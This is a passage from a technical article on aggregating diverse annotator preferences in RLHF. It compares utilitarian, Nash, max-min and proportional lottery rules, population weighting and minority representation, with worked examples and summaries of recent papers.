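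The lottery's main drawback is that it never uses B, because it depends only on first choices. It would still never use B if B were worth 0.99 to everyone. The Nash policy with zero points of 0, half A and half B, raises type 2's value to 0.35 without lowering type 1's. Any mixture of A and B with between 50% and 71% A is at least as good for both types as the lottery. The loss from using the lottery can grow with the number of types, as in the earlier example of ten annotators with different favorites.

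A developer can recover this loss by using the lottery as the benchmark for the Nash rule. With zero points of 0.8 and 0.2 and 80/20 weights, the Nash policy answers A 67% of the time and B 33%, which gives the two types values of 0.87 and 0.23. Both types gain, and the result still doesn't depend on the shift or scale of either type's rewards. But the developer now needs to know how each type values B, which gives the types a reason to misreport that value.

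### Mixing the trained policies

With a language model, the developer can train a policy π_k for each type and let the lottery choose which one answers. The probability of a response is then

π_mix(y) = Σ w_k π_k(y).

This is the arithmetic average of the types' policies, whereas maximizing a weighted sum of rewards gives their normalized geometric average. Here are both for the running example, with 80/20 weights, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

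| Policy | A | B | C | Values to types 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 79% | 2% | 19% | 0.80, 0.21 |
| Geometric average | 86% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.94, 0.10 |

The arithmetic average favors responses that some type strongly wants. If type 2's policy gives C 95% of the time, the mixture gives C at least 19% of the time, however much type 1 dislikes it. The geometric average avoids responses that any type's policy makes very unlikely, so it almost never gives C and gives B more often.

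Instead of keeping every type's policy running, the developer can train one model to imitate responses sampled from each π_k in proportion to w_k. This training minimizes Σ w_k KL(π_k ‖ π), the weighted divergence of the types' policies from the shared one, and the arithmetic average is the policy that minimizes it. The geometric average minimizes the weighted divergence in the other direction. The lottery must pick a type for the whole response, because picking again for every word could produce an answer that switches from one type's view to another's in the middle of a sentence.

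A heavier KL penalty weakens proportionality because it pulls every type's policy toward the reference. With β = 0.5, the mixture in the running example answers A only 52% of the time, B 29% and C 19%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a single set of model parameters can match the average value that each type gets from the lottery, exactly or as closely as desired, although the model's answers to particular questions may differ from the lottery's. They also show that pooled training can produce such a model if annotators answer without noise and each type's share of the labels is the same on every question.

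Ordinary RLHF can fail to preserve annotators' shares even when there are only two responses. If 80% of annotators always choose A over C and the other 20% always choose C, the pooled reward gap is 1.39. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy gives A 80% of the time, as the lottery would. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of A rise from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1, so the policy almost never gives the minority's answer. The pooled reward model represents the 80/20 split correctly in both cases, and the minority's share is lost when the policy is optimized against it.

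### When the shares are unknown

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask how close a developer can get to proportionality with only pooled, unlabelled comparisons. They assume that every annotator strictly ranks the M candidate responses and always answers according to that ranking. They group annotators by favorite response, so two types with the same favorite count as one group.

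They want a rule to satisfy four conditions:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks one response above another, the policy gives it at least as much probability.
- Population-proportional alignment: each group's favorite has a probability of at least α times the group's share, for some α above 0. An α of 1 means exact proportionality.
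- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting, a group with share w can raise its favorite's probability to at most γ_1·w + γ_2, where γ_1 is positive and the two constants sum to 1.

Standard RLHF and Nash learning fail the last two conditions. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, both methods always give that response, at least without a KL penalty. Random dictatorship satisfies all four conditions, with α = 1. It satisfies this version of Pareto efficiency even though it ignores B. The condition compares single responses, and neither A nor C is worse than B for everyone.

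Pooled comparisons, however, don't reveal the shares that random dictatorship needs. Kim and colleagues give an example of two populations:

- In the first, one third of people rank the responses y1, y2, y3, one third rank them y2, y1, y3, and one third rank them y3, y1, y2.
- In the second, two thirds rank them y1, y2, y3 and one third rank them y3, y2, y1.

In both populations, y1 beats y2, y1 beats y3 and y2 beats y3, each with two thirds of the votes. Yet a third of the first population ranks y2 first, and nobody in the second does.

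The comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose favorite is y_i votes for it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its worst result, u_i, which is the lowest fraction of votes it wins against any other response. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues gives each response a probability proportional to this limit:

π(y_i) = u_i / Σ u_j.

In the example, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Each group's favorite gets at least 75% of the group's share, whichever population is real. In general, the guaranteed fraction is 1/Σ u_j, which a developer can compute from the data.

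If annotators in the running example answered without noise, the limits would be 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C. The policy would answer A 67% of the time, and B and C 17% of the time each. It would sometimes answer B, even though B is nobody's favorite, because the comparisons are consistent with 20% of people liking B best.

Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w cannot raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying, and the limit is often much lower. In the running example, type 2 could raise C's probability from 17% to 20% by pretending to rank B last. But the policy would then never choose B, and type 2's real value would fall from 0.28 to 0.20. The measure of manipulation, like the measure of proportionality, counts only first choices.

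With M possible responses, no algorithm that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population. Suppose every comparison is a 50/50 tie. The data give no reason to favor any response, but half the population may rank one response first while the other half ranks it last. If the algorithm gives every response equal probability, that response gets 1/M, which is 2/M of its group's 1/2 share.

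Proportional rules also conflict with majority rule. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, a majority rule must always give that response, while a proportional rule must sometimes give the other. Kim and colleagues allow a compromise by multiplying each u_i by exp(κu_i) before normalizing, where the developer chooses κ. Increasing κ moves the policy toward the majority's choice.

They tested the method on the rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people and on a language model with 3 billion parameters. One language task used simulated preferences among ten colors. The other two used pairs of answers written by GPT-4.1 for two groups in an 80/20 split. The groups wanted simple or expert answers in one task and friendly or unfriendly answers in the other. In the table, the win rate is measured against random choice for films and against the original model for the other tasks. The alignment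 level is the lowest ratio, across groups, of the probability of a group's favorite to the group's share. The proportional method has κ = 0.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Alignment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colors | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Colors | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| Simple or expert answers | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
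| Simple or expert answers | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |

The film results support the theory, but the language model results are much weaker. When only two responses are in contention, the method should match the shares exactly, yet in the third task one group's answers appeared at only 14% of its share, hardly better than with DPO. Kim and colleagues partly attribute the unclear results in the last two tasks to using GPT-4.1 to classify the trained model's answers. They present the experiments as initial evidence.

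Noise and paraphrases also cause problems for the method. If annotators in the running example follow the Bradley-Terry model, A's worst result is 55%, so the supposed upper limit on its group's share falls below the true 80%, and the method answers A only 40% of the time. Even without noise, adding two paraphrases of C can raise the combined probability of the three wordings from 17% to 38%, because each wording gets its own limit of 20%.

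A developer who has already estimated the types and their shares avoids the identification problem and therefore the 2/M limit. Each type's reward model also distinguishes the type's favorite response from its members' occasional mistakes. Errors in the estimated shares have a limited effect. If the developer estimates type 2's share as 25% instead of 20%, C's probability rises by five percentage points, whereas a small change in weight can switch the utilitarian policy from one response to another. The conflict with majority rule and the loss from ignoring second choices remain.

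### Reward models that vote like the population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also work without annotator labels, but try to match how annotators split on every pair of responses. They fit an ensemble, which is a small set of reward models whose weights sum to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, whenever 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the weight do too. Its error is the average squared difference between the percentage of annotators and the percentage of weight. In the running example without noise, the two type rewards with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 form a perfectly calibrated ensemble.

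A small ensemble can approximately represent a large population. Suppose a fraction p of the population prefers y1 to y2, and we pick k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. The fraction of the sample that prefers y1 has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). For k = 25, the standard deviation is therefore at most 10 percentage points, so some ensemble of 25 reward functions has a typical error no larger than that, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every percentage is known.

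In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time. Each new model learns from the ensemble's remaining errors, and the method then readjusts all the weights. The models train on percentages, so each pair needs several judgments. On four data sets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error on new prompts than any single reward model could achieve if it had to predict 100% support for one side of each pair. That standard is easy to beat, and a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70/30 split, so the result doesn't show that several reward models are necessary.

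A calibrated ensemble may still misrepresent first choices. In the example of two populations with identical pairwise comparisons, an ensemble made up of the second population's two rankings is perfectly calibrated to the first population. But a third of the first population ranks y2 first, and neither member of the ensemble does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't recover how often people would choose a response from a larger set.

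Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study what a small ensemble can preserve when the developer knows everyone's full ranking. The ensemble has k equally weighted rankings, so a view held by at least 1/k of the population should appear in at least one of them. They prove that k rankings can always represent first choices in this sense, and that an algorithm can find them efficiently. But for any k of at least 2, there are populations for which no k rankings can represent preferences between every pair of responses in this sense. This problem disappears if all the responses lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal, as when A, B and C run from one political position to another. In the running example, five rankings would then have room for type 2's view, but four need not include it, because type 2's 20% share is less than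 a quarter.

A calibrated ensemble doesn't determine a single policy. Developers usually train a separate policy on each reward model. The system can then pick one at random according to the weights, let users choose, or show several answers together. Picking at random again puts compromise responses such as B at a disadvantage. Each policy is trained on only one reward model, so B appears often only if some model in the ensemble ranks it first or a strong KL penalty keeps it in the mixture. A developer could instead combine the reward models into a single target, but would then have to choose a welfare function.

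### Should answers appear as often as people hold them?

Proportional answers are easiest to justify when variety is valuable and no answer is much worse than the others. A story generator that always followed the majority's taste would produce the same kind of story for everyone, while a proportional one would reflect the range of tastes over many requests. On political questions, proportionality also prevents a view held by 51% of people from becoming the only one users see. This argument assumes that a type's share should determine its influence.

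But the lottery doesn't necessarily give users their preferred answers more often. If users have the same 80/20 split as the annotators, always answering A gives 80% of them their favorite. The lottery gives type 1 users their favorite 80% of the time and type 2 users theirs 20% of the time, or 68% overall. Spreading the disappointment more evenly may justify this drop, but the lottery helps type 2 users much less than answering B would.

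Matching the overall shares can also hide serious mistakes. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swapped the two groups' rates would still match the overall 50%. This could happen even without user labels if the wording of prompts reveals which group the user belongs to.

Another objection is that the lottery is inconsistent. Two people who ask the same question get different answers 32% of the time. That is harmless if they ask for a poem, but hard to defend if they ask whether they qualify for a benefit. The developer could make one draw per user and keep it, so that each person always gets the answers that the same type prefers, but some users would then always get the answers of a type they disagree with.

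Conitzer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a voting rule picks a few representative answers and the system lists them in a single response. Everyone who asks can see the same range of views. This works better for requests for opinions than for tasks that need one usable result, such as a statement on behalf of a committee.

The most serious objection is that random dictatorship can give harmful answers. If 2% of annotators prefer dangerous medical advice, it gives that advice to about 20,000 of every million people who ask. The geometric average would nearly eliminate the advice if the other types' policies almost never gave it. A developer who wants proportional answers must therefore exclude unacceptable responses before running the lottery, and justify those exclusions on grounds other than how many people hold each view. For highly contested questions, Halpern, Procaccia and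 colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though they caution that apparently neutral answers can have a hidden slant and that too many refusals make a system less useful.

They also propose removing outliers, which are reward models that disagree with the population far more often than the best single reward model would. They prove that an ensemble can stay approximately calibrated without its most extreme members, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. For example, if the best reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 16% of the time, a cutoff at six times that rate removes only models that disagree more than 96% of the time. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the removal adds at most 20 percentage points to the typical error.

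Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm. In the running example without noise, type 2 ranks the three responses in the opposite order from type 1, so its reward model disagrees with a random annotator 80% of the time, compared with 20% for type 1's. A developer who removed every reward model with more than three times the lowest disagreement would remove type 2's, even though none of type 2's preferences are dangerous.

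## How much group size should count

In the running example, type 1 makes up 80% of the population, and most of the calculations so far have used that share as its weight. Developers rarely know these shares. The data show how many comparisons and annotators came from each type, but those proportions may differ from the ones in the population the system will affect. Even if the shares are known, someone must decide whether a type four times as large should count four times as much.

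### Three different shares

Suppose a developer recruits 60 annotators from type 1, who judge 10 pairs of responses each, and 40 from type 2, who have more free time and judge 35 each. Type 1 then supplies 30% of the comparisons, although it makes up 60% of the annotators and 80% of the people affected. Weighting the types by each of these shares leads to a different utilitarian policy.

| Share used as the weight | Type 1 | Type 2 | Utilitarian choice | Nash policy (zero at worst response) |
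|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 30% | 70% | C | B |
| Annotators | 60% | 40% | B | B |
| People affected | 80% | 20% | A | A 50%, B 50% |

The usual training loss averages over comparisons, so annotators who label more comparisons have more influence. A pooled reward model adds a further weighting. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed features, the pooled fit recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, in which each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the first response. On a given pair, a user who picks one response 60% of the time has a weight of 0.24, while a user who picks it 90% of the time has a weight of 0.09. The second user's reward gap is 5.4 times as large but contributes only about twice as much to the pooled reward.

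Fitting a separate reward model for each type removes both effects, except where regularization makes the scale of a type's rewards depend on how much data it has. Developers then tend to weight each type by its share of annotators, which is convenient because clustering methods already give the number of annotators assigned to each type. To weight types by their share of the people affected, developers need to get that figure from another source.

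The first two shares sometimes produce nearly the same result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates one statistic twice, once weighting every case equally and once weighting every annotator equally, and the two values differ by less than one point in each category. This is reassuring only for those 44 cases, but a developer can easily run the same check on other data.

A system can affect people who don't use it. Conitzer and colleagues start from a "stakeholder population" of everyone the system will affect, and note that someone else may have to represent small children and animals. Each type's share of users can also vary by question, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. If type 2 consists mostly of parents, it might make up 20% of all users but 70% of those who ask about childcare. A single weight for all prompts would then undercount type 2 on the questions that concern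 it most.

### Reweighting to a target population

Survey researchers correct unrepresentative samples by post-stratification. They divide people into groups, or strata, and give each person in a stratum the weight

share of the population in the stratum / share of the sample in the stratum.

Suppose half of younger people and 90% of older people belong to type 1. If three quarters of the annotators are young, type 1 makes up 60% of the annotators. If a quarter of the population is young, type 1 makes up 80% of the population. Post-stratification gives each young annotator a weight of 1/3 and each older one a weight of 3, which brings type 1's weighted share to 80%. To stop prolific annotators from counting extra, the developer also divides each annotator's weight by the number of comparisons that person made.

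Unequal weights make estimates less precise. With these weights, 100 annotators provide about as much information as 43 equally weighted ones, because the result depends heavily on 25 older people. The method also assumes that annotators resemble other people in their age group. If people with strong political views are more likely to sign up as annotators at every age, age weights won't correct for that.

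*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction on classifiers for offensive tweets. The researchers simulated a population split equally between people who are quick to call a tweet offensive and people who are slow to do so. In one training set, the slow group supplied two thirds of the labels, so its labels got a weight of 0.75 and the quick group's got 1.5. Because the second weight is twice the first, the researchers applied the correction by duplicating every label from the quick group.

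After this correction, the classifier's predicted probabilities were about as accurate as with representative data. Its yes-or-no decisions hardly changed in any condition, since a modest shift in probability changes a decision only when the probability is near the threshold. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, duplication didn't help on the full test set but seemed to help on ambiguous tweets.

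Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied the idea to language models. They used PRISM, a data set that records annotators' demographics, and took US adults as their target population. Their method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery to meet demographic quotas. One version trains only on comparisons from a panel of 145 people drawn this way. Another keeps all 1,394 annotators and weights each by their probability of being drawn. Both versions divide each person's weight by the number of comparisons that person made.

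They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version. Another language model judged the answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The model trained on the panel won 61.8% of judgments against the model trained on the unweighted data, while the model trained with weights won only 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

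Sana and colleagues prove that weighting gives the same training objective as the average over all possible panels, so representativeness alone can't explain why the panel version did so much better than the weighted one. They trained on only one panel, which had a tenth of the data. Because the number of updates was the same, each of its comparisons came up about 20 times instead of twice, though the ranking held in a check with shorter training. The weighted version is the cleaner test of reweighting, but its effect was small and combines demographic weights with the correction for prolific annotators.

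If a developer has already fitted a reward model to each type, reweighting only requires a new estimate of each type's weight, w_k. The developer adds up the demographic weights of the annotators in that type and divides by the total for all annotators. With a pooled reward model, even representative data don't guarantee the best policy for the population. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when pooled training finishes, the effects of giving each source of data slightly more weight average to zero across sources, but giving more weight to a particular source could still raise average welfare.

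### Between equal weights and size weights

Let n_k be type k's share of the affected population. A simple family of weights is

w_k = n_k^γ / Σ n_j^γ.

At γ = 1 the weights equal the population shares, and at γ = 0 all types have the same weight. Values in between give larger types more weight, but not in full proportion to their size. With an 80/20 split, γ = 0.5 gives type 1 a weight of 2/3. The utilitarian rule picks B when γ is below about 0.40 and A when it is above.

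Lionel Penrose proposed γ = 0.5 in 1946 for votes between countries. He assumed that citizens vote independently, so their votes partly cancel out and any one citizen is less likely to be decisive in a large country. Members of an annotator type mostly agree with one another, so his argument doesn't apply to them.

The choice of γ matters more under some welfare functions than others. The table varies type 1's weight w and leaves out the KL penalty. The Nash rule uses each type's worst response as that type's zero point.

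| Weight on type 1 | Utilitarian | Nash | Nash values to types 1 and 2 | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C | B 33%, C 67% | 0.20, 0.90 | A 9%, B 91% |
| 0.2 | C | B 67%, C 33% | 0.40, 0.80 | A 9%, B 91% |
| 0.4 | B | B | 0.60, 0.70 | A 9%, B 91% |
| 0.6 | B | B | 0.60, 0.70 | A 9%, B 91% |
| 0.7 | A | A 25%, B 75% | 0.70, 0.53 | A 9%, B 91% |
| 0.8 | A | A 50%, B 50% | 0.80, 0.35 | A 9%, B 91% |
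| 0.9 | A | A 75%, B 25% | 0.90, 0.18 | A 9%, B 91% |

As type 1's weight w changes, the utilitarian choice jumps at the thresholds found earlier, w = 1/3 and w = 7/11, while the Nash policy changes gradually and the egalitarian policy stays the same. Above w = 0.6, the Nash policy answers A with probability 2.5w − 1.5 and B otherwise. Below w = 0.3, it answers C with probability 1 − w/0.3 and B otherwise. Between these points it always answers B, so a developer who knows only that w is between 0.3 and 0.6 doesn't need a better estimate.

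If the developer gives type 1 a weight of 0.7 instead of the true 0.8, the Nash policy's value to type 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and its value to type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.53. The utilitarian policy stays the same because both weights are above 7/11. Random dictatorship, like the Nash rule, responds gradually to changes in the weight.

### Splitting and copying types

Equal weights make the result depend on how the clustering method divides annotators into types. With two equally weighted types, B beats A by 0.65 to 0.50. If the method splits type 1 into two types with identical reward models, type 1's original members get two thirds of the total weight, and A beats B by 0.67 to 0.63, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash rule moves in the same direction but less abruptly, from always answering B to answering A 17% of the time.

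Splitting a type into m identical parts of equal size multiplies its total weight relative to the other types by m^(1−γ). This factor is 1 only when γ = 1, so size weights are the only member of the family that splitting doesn't affect. Max-min is also unaffected, as noted earlier.

A new type with unusual rewards can change the max-min policy a lot, however small the type is. Suppose the clustering method finds a third type that makes up 1% of the population and gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The max-min policy changes from 9% A and 91% B to 62.5% B and 37.5% C. This raises the value to the new type from 0.27 to 0.375 and lowers the value to type 1 from 0.64 to 0.375. When the types are weighted by their sizes (79%, 20% and 1%), the utilitarian rule still picks A, and the Nash policy's probability of A falls only from 50% to 47.5%.

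If the third type is real and its low rewards mean the system serves it badly, an egalitarian would welcome the change. But if the type is an artifact of clustering, 79% of the population has lost two fifths of its reward because of a mistake about 1% of the annotators.

An organized group could exploit either weighting. If size weights are based on the number of annotators of each type, the group could register extra accounts. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by participating several times. Under equal weights, the group could answer in two slightly different ways so that the clustering method treats it as two types. Estimating type shares from a survey of verified participants would prevent extra accounts from changing the size weights, but it wouldn't stop a group from posing as two types under equal weights, which ignore the shares.

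### Small types and noisy rewards

Group size also affects how accurately a developer can estimate each type's reward. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that type. If every annotator makes the same number of comparisons, the typical error for a type with 5% of the annotators is about 4.4 times as large as for a type with the other 95%.

Pessimistic estimates can give a type with little data more influence under the Nash rule, but the effect depends on the rule. If pessimism lowers type 2's estimated value by 0.1 for every policy, max-min switches from answering A 9% of the time and B 91% of the time to always answering B, and type 2's real value rises from 0.64 to 0.70. The utilitarian choice doesn't change, because every response loses the same amount.

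Pessimism can hurt a small type if the uncertainty differs between responses. Suppose type 2's members have rarely judged B, and pessimism lowers their estimated reward for it from 0.7 to 0.3. With equal weights, B's score falls from 0.65 to 0.45, below the 0.50 that A and C each score. The policy then no longer chooses B, the compromise, because too few members of the small type have judged it.

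A better remedy is to collect more comparisons from small types. The number of comparisons a type supplies doesn't have to determine its weight, so a developer could collect 1,000 from each of two types and still use 80/20 weights in the sum. If the comparisons are equally noisy, dividing them between types in proportion to the weights gives the most precise estimate of the weighted sum. Under max-min, any type might turn out to be the worst off, so equal numbers make more sense.

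Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make this allocation explicit. They let a language model predict most people's choices and use a limited budget of human answers where they expect these to help most. The value of asking a person one more question is roughly

expected improvement in accuracy × the person's fixed weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ−1).

With ρ = −5, a person counts 2.5 times as much if the training labels represent their preferences with an accuracy score of 0.7 rather than 0.9. A separate fixed weight doubles the priority of a chosen 10% of people in the experiments. With these settings, replacing 20% of the predicted answers with true ones closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between policies trained only on predicted answers and policies trained only on true ones. The people and their "true" answers came from synthetic data sets, so the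 result doesn't yet show how much real annotators would help.

### What happens as a minority shrinks

The experiments with MaxMin-RLHF at ratios up to 10 to 1 compared it with pooled training. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested how well MaxMin-RLHF performs for the minority as the minority gets smaller. In a repeat of the film-review experiment, the minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. Giving a small type full priority, as max-min does, helps little if the reward model misrepresents what its members want.

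Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons, then learns how each group combines them. They tested it with artificial groups on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also preferred them short. For mathematics, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. Beyond that, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score on the film and mathematics tasks and, in brackets, how often the minority preferred the trained model's answer to one from a model trained with the true rewards.

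| Task | Minority share | Separate reward models | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 (21%) | 0.687 (25%) |
| Film reviews | 5% | 0.628 (25%) | 0.690 (26%) |
| Film reviews | 10% | 0.647 (28%) | 0.706 (32%) |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 (24%) | 0.725 (31%) |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 (20%) | 0.310 (30%) |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 (5%) | 0.288 (25%) |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 (11%) | 0.293 (29%) |
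| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 (31%) | 0.277 (25%) |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 (32%) | 0.270 (23%) |

Training with the true rewards gave the minority 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. The film-review scores fit the theory well. Both methods improved as the minority grew, and sharing features helped most when the minority was smallest. In mathematics, sharing features helped when the minority made up 10% or less and hurt from 15%, perhaps because the shared features restrict a group that has enough data of its own. But separate reward models also did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which sample size can't explain. The results probably vary a lot between training runs, so the exact crossover point is very uncertain.

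Mukherjee and colleagues also derive error bounds, which depend on the size of the group when each group has a separate reward model and on the size of the whole data set when groups share features. The second bound can't hold for an arbitrarily small group. If a group has supplied no comparisons, the developer can't tell how that group combines the shared features, even if the developer knows those features perfectly.

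Their method is also pessimistic, but it subtracts the same amount from every group's value under a given policy. This steers the policy away from responses that the data cover poorly without changing which group counts as worst off.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives each group its own guarantee. Its algorithm learns how often to give each response to users in each group, using one comparison per annotator. Groups may overlap, and someone who belongs to several receives a mixture. With T annotators, the error for a group that makes up a fraction p of the population shrinks roughly as 1/√(Tp). For the same error, a group with 5% of the population needs a total sample four times as large as a group with 20%.

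The experiments measure distortion, defined here as the average utility a group could get from its best fixed policy divided by what it actually gets. One experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. In another, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different characters.

| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, answers |
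|---|---|---|
| Different policies for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained policy, all responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, both methods that learned one policy for everyone left the worst-served group further behind than no training did. They raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. This is good evidence that population averages can hide losses to particular groups.

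Brodkey and colleagues achieve the lowest distortion by giving different users different policies, so they don't have to decide how much each type should count. In the running example, separate policies could reduce both types' distortion to 1. With one shared policy, the worst-served type's distortion is at least 1.57, because no policy gives both types more than 0.636.

Unequal results can have causes other than unequal group sizes. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 annotators who made 971 comparisons. One group wanted concise answers, another detailed ones, and a third technical ones. A pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy was 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst. Using a separate reward model for each cluster of comparisons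 raised overall accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a majority dominating two minorities, but each of their three groups had 20 annotators. Something else must have favored one group. For example, preferences for short and long answers might have canceled out in the pooled model, leaving the third group's preferences intact. The test data came from a quarter of the annotators. If split evenly, that is roughly 80 comparisons per group, which gives each group's accuracy a standard error of at least 5 percentage points. The overall improvement is convincing, but the narrower gap between groups could be due to chance. Gopinadh and colleagues also trained only reward models, not a policy, so the experiment doesn't show how any welfare function would treat the three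 groups.

### People, viewpoints and the badly off

The case for weighting types by size is that every person should count equally. Social choice theorists call the corresponding condition anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. If two types split the population 80/20 but get equal weight, each member of type 2, the smaller type, counts four times as much as each member of type 1. If type 2 made up only 1% of the population, each member would count 99 times as much. Such a difference is hard to justify to someone in the larger type who has just as much at stake in the answer.

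Conitzer and colleagues allow exceptions to anonymity, because some annotators may know more about the subject and some may have copied their views from others. Expertise is a good reason to give annotators extra weight when they judge whether medical advice is correct, but a weaker reason when they judge whether its tone is too blunt.

The case for equal weights is that a viewpoint can deserve consideration however many people hold it. The number of annotators who speak a language or belong to a religion is often an accident of recruitment or history. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish covering the views people hold from matching how common those views are, and only matching requires population shares. Equal treatment of viewpoints is therefore sensible for an answer that surveys a debate. It is harder to defend when the policy must choose one side, because someone then has to decide what counts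 as a separate viewpoint.

A third view gives priority to people who are badly off, whatever the size of their group. Max-min is the most extreme version, and the power means from the first section are milder ones. Ding and colleagues prove that the fixed weights stop affecting the best allocation when ρ, their counterpart to p, is low enough, provided that only one allocation maximizes the lowest value. In the running example, the choice of weights also matters less as p falls. At p = 0, which is the Nash rule, the policy gives A half the time with size weights and never with equal weights. At p = −5, the figures are 17% and 4%, and both approach the max-min policy's 9% as p falls further.

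Weights can also change during training. *APPA* (2026) adjusts them based on the rewards each group has received so far, while keeping the groups' data separate. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the worst-served group's performance by up to 28% over plain averaging. Overall performance was also usually higher than under a rule that considers only the worst-served group.

Equal weights favor small types even when those types are doing well, so they don't reliably protect the badly off. Suppose all of type 2's rewards rise by 2 and everyone agrees that this reflects a real advantage. Type 2 is then better off than type 1 under every policy, but the equally weighted sum still picks B over A, which gives each member of type 1 a reward 0.4 lower than under A. The Nash rule with 80/20 weights and zero points fixed at 0 would pick A, as would max-min. A developer who cares about both group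 size and disadvantage can therefore use population shares as the weights and a lower p to give priority to those with less. Giving that priority still requires a judgment about which type is worse off.

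## Training one policy, and how much the choice of rule changes

A developer who has chosen a welfare function and the type weights still has to decide whether to average rewards over the policy's responses before or after combining them across types. Most of the calculations so far have averaged each type's reward first and then combined the averages, W(E[r_1], E[r_2]). The alternative is to combine the types' rewards for each response and then average the results, E[W(r_1, r_2)]. The order can matter for every rule except a weighted sum.

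### Average first or combine first

The table gives scores for three policies from the running example under both rules, with equal weights and zero points of 0. The Nash score is the square root of the product.

| Policy | Values to types 1 and 2 | Utilitarian, either order | Nash, average first | Nash, combine first | Egalitarian, average first | Egalitarian, combine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
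| Fair coin between A and C | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A 9%, B 91% | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Combining first lowers the coin's score to 0 under the Nash and egalitarian rules, because every response gives one type nothing. For rules that penalize inequality, combining first never gives a higher score than averaging first, by Jensen's inequality for concave functions. Fan and colleagues use it because this makes it the stricter test of fairness.

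Combining the rewards first, into one fixed score per response, also removes any reason to randomize. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. In the example, that is B under both the Nash and egalitarian rules, so the policy no longer includes the small share of A that raised the lowest average to 0.64.

Which order is better depends on how often people use the system. According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), combining first suits cases where the result of a single run matters most, and averaging first suits policies that run many times while rewards accumulate. A statement on behalf of a committee is the first kind of case. An assistant that answers the same person's questions every day is closer to the second, since that person's good and bad results even out. But the members of a type don't share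 their rewards. If each person asks only once, the coin gives half of type 1 a reward of 1 and the other half 0, so nobody receives the average of 0.5.

### An exponential rule for each response

The aggregation formula of Park and colleagues combines first. With type weights added, the score of a response is

R_α(y) = (1/α) log Σ w_k exp(α r_k(y)).

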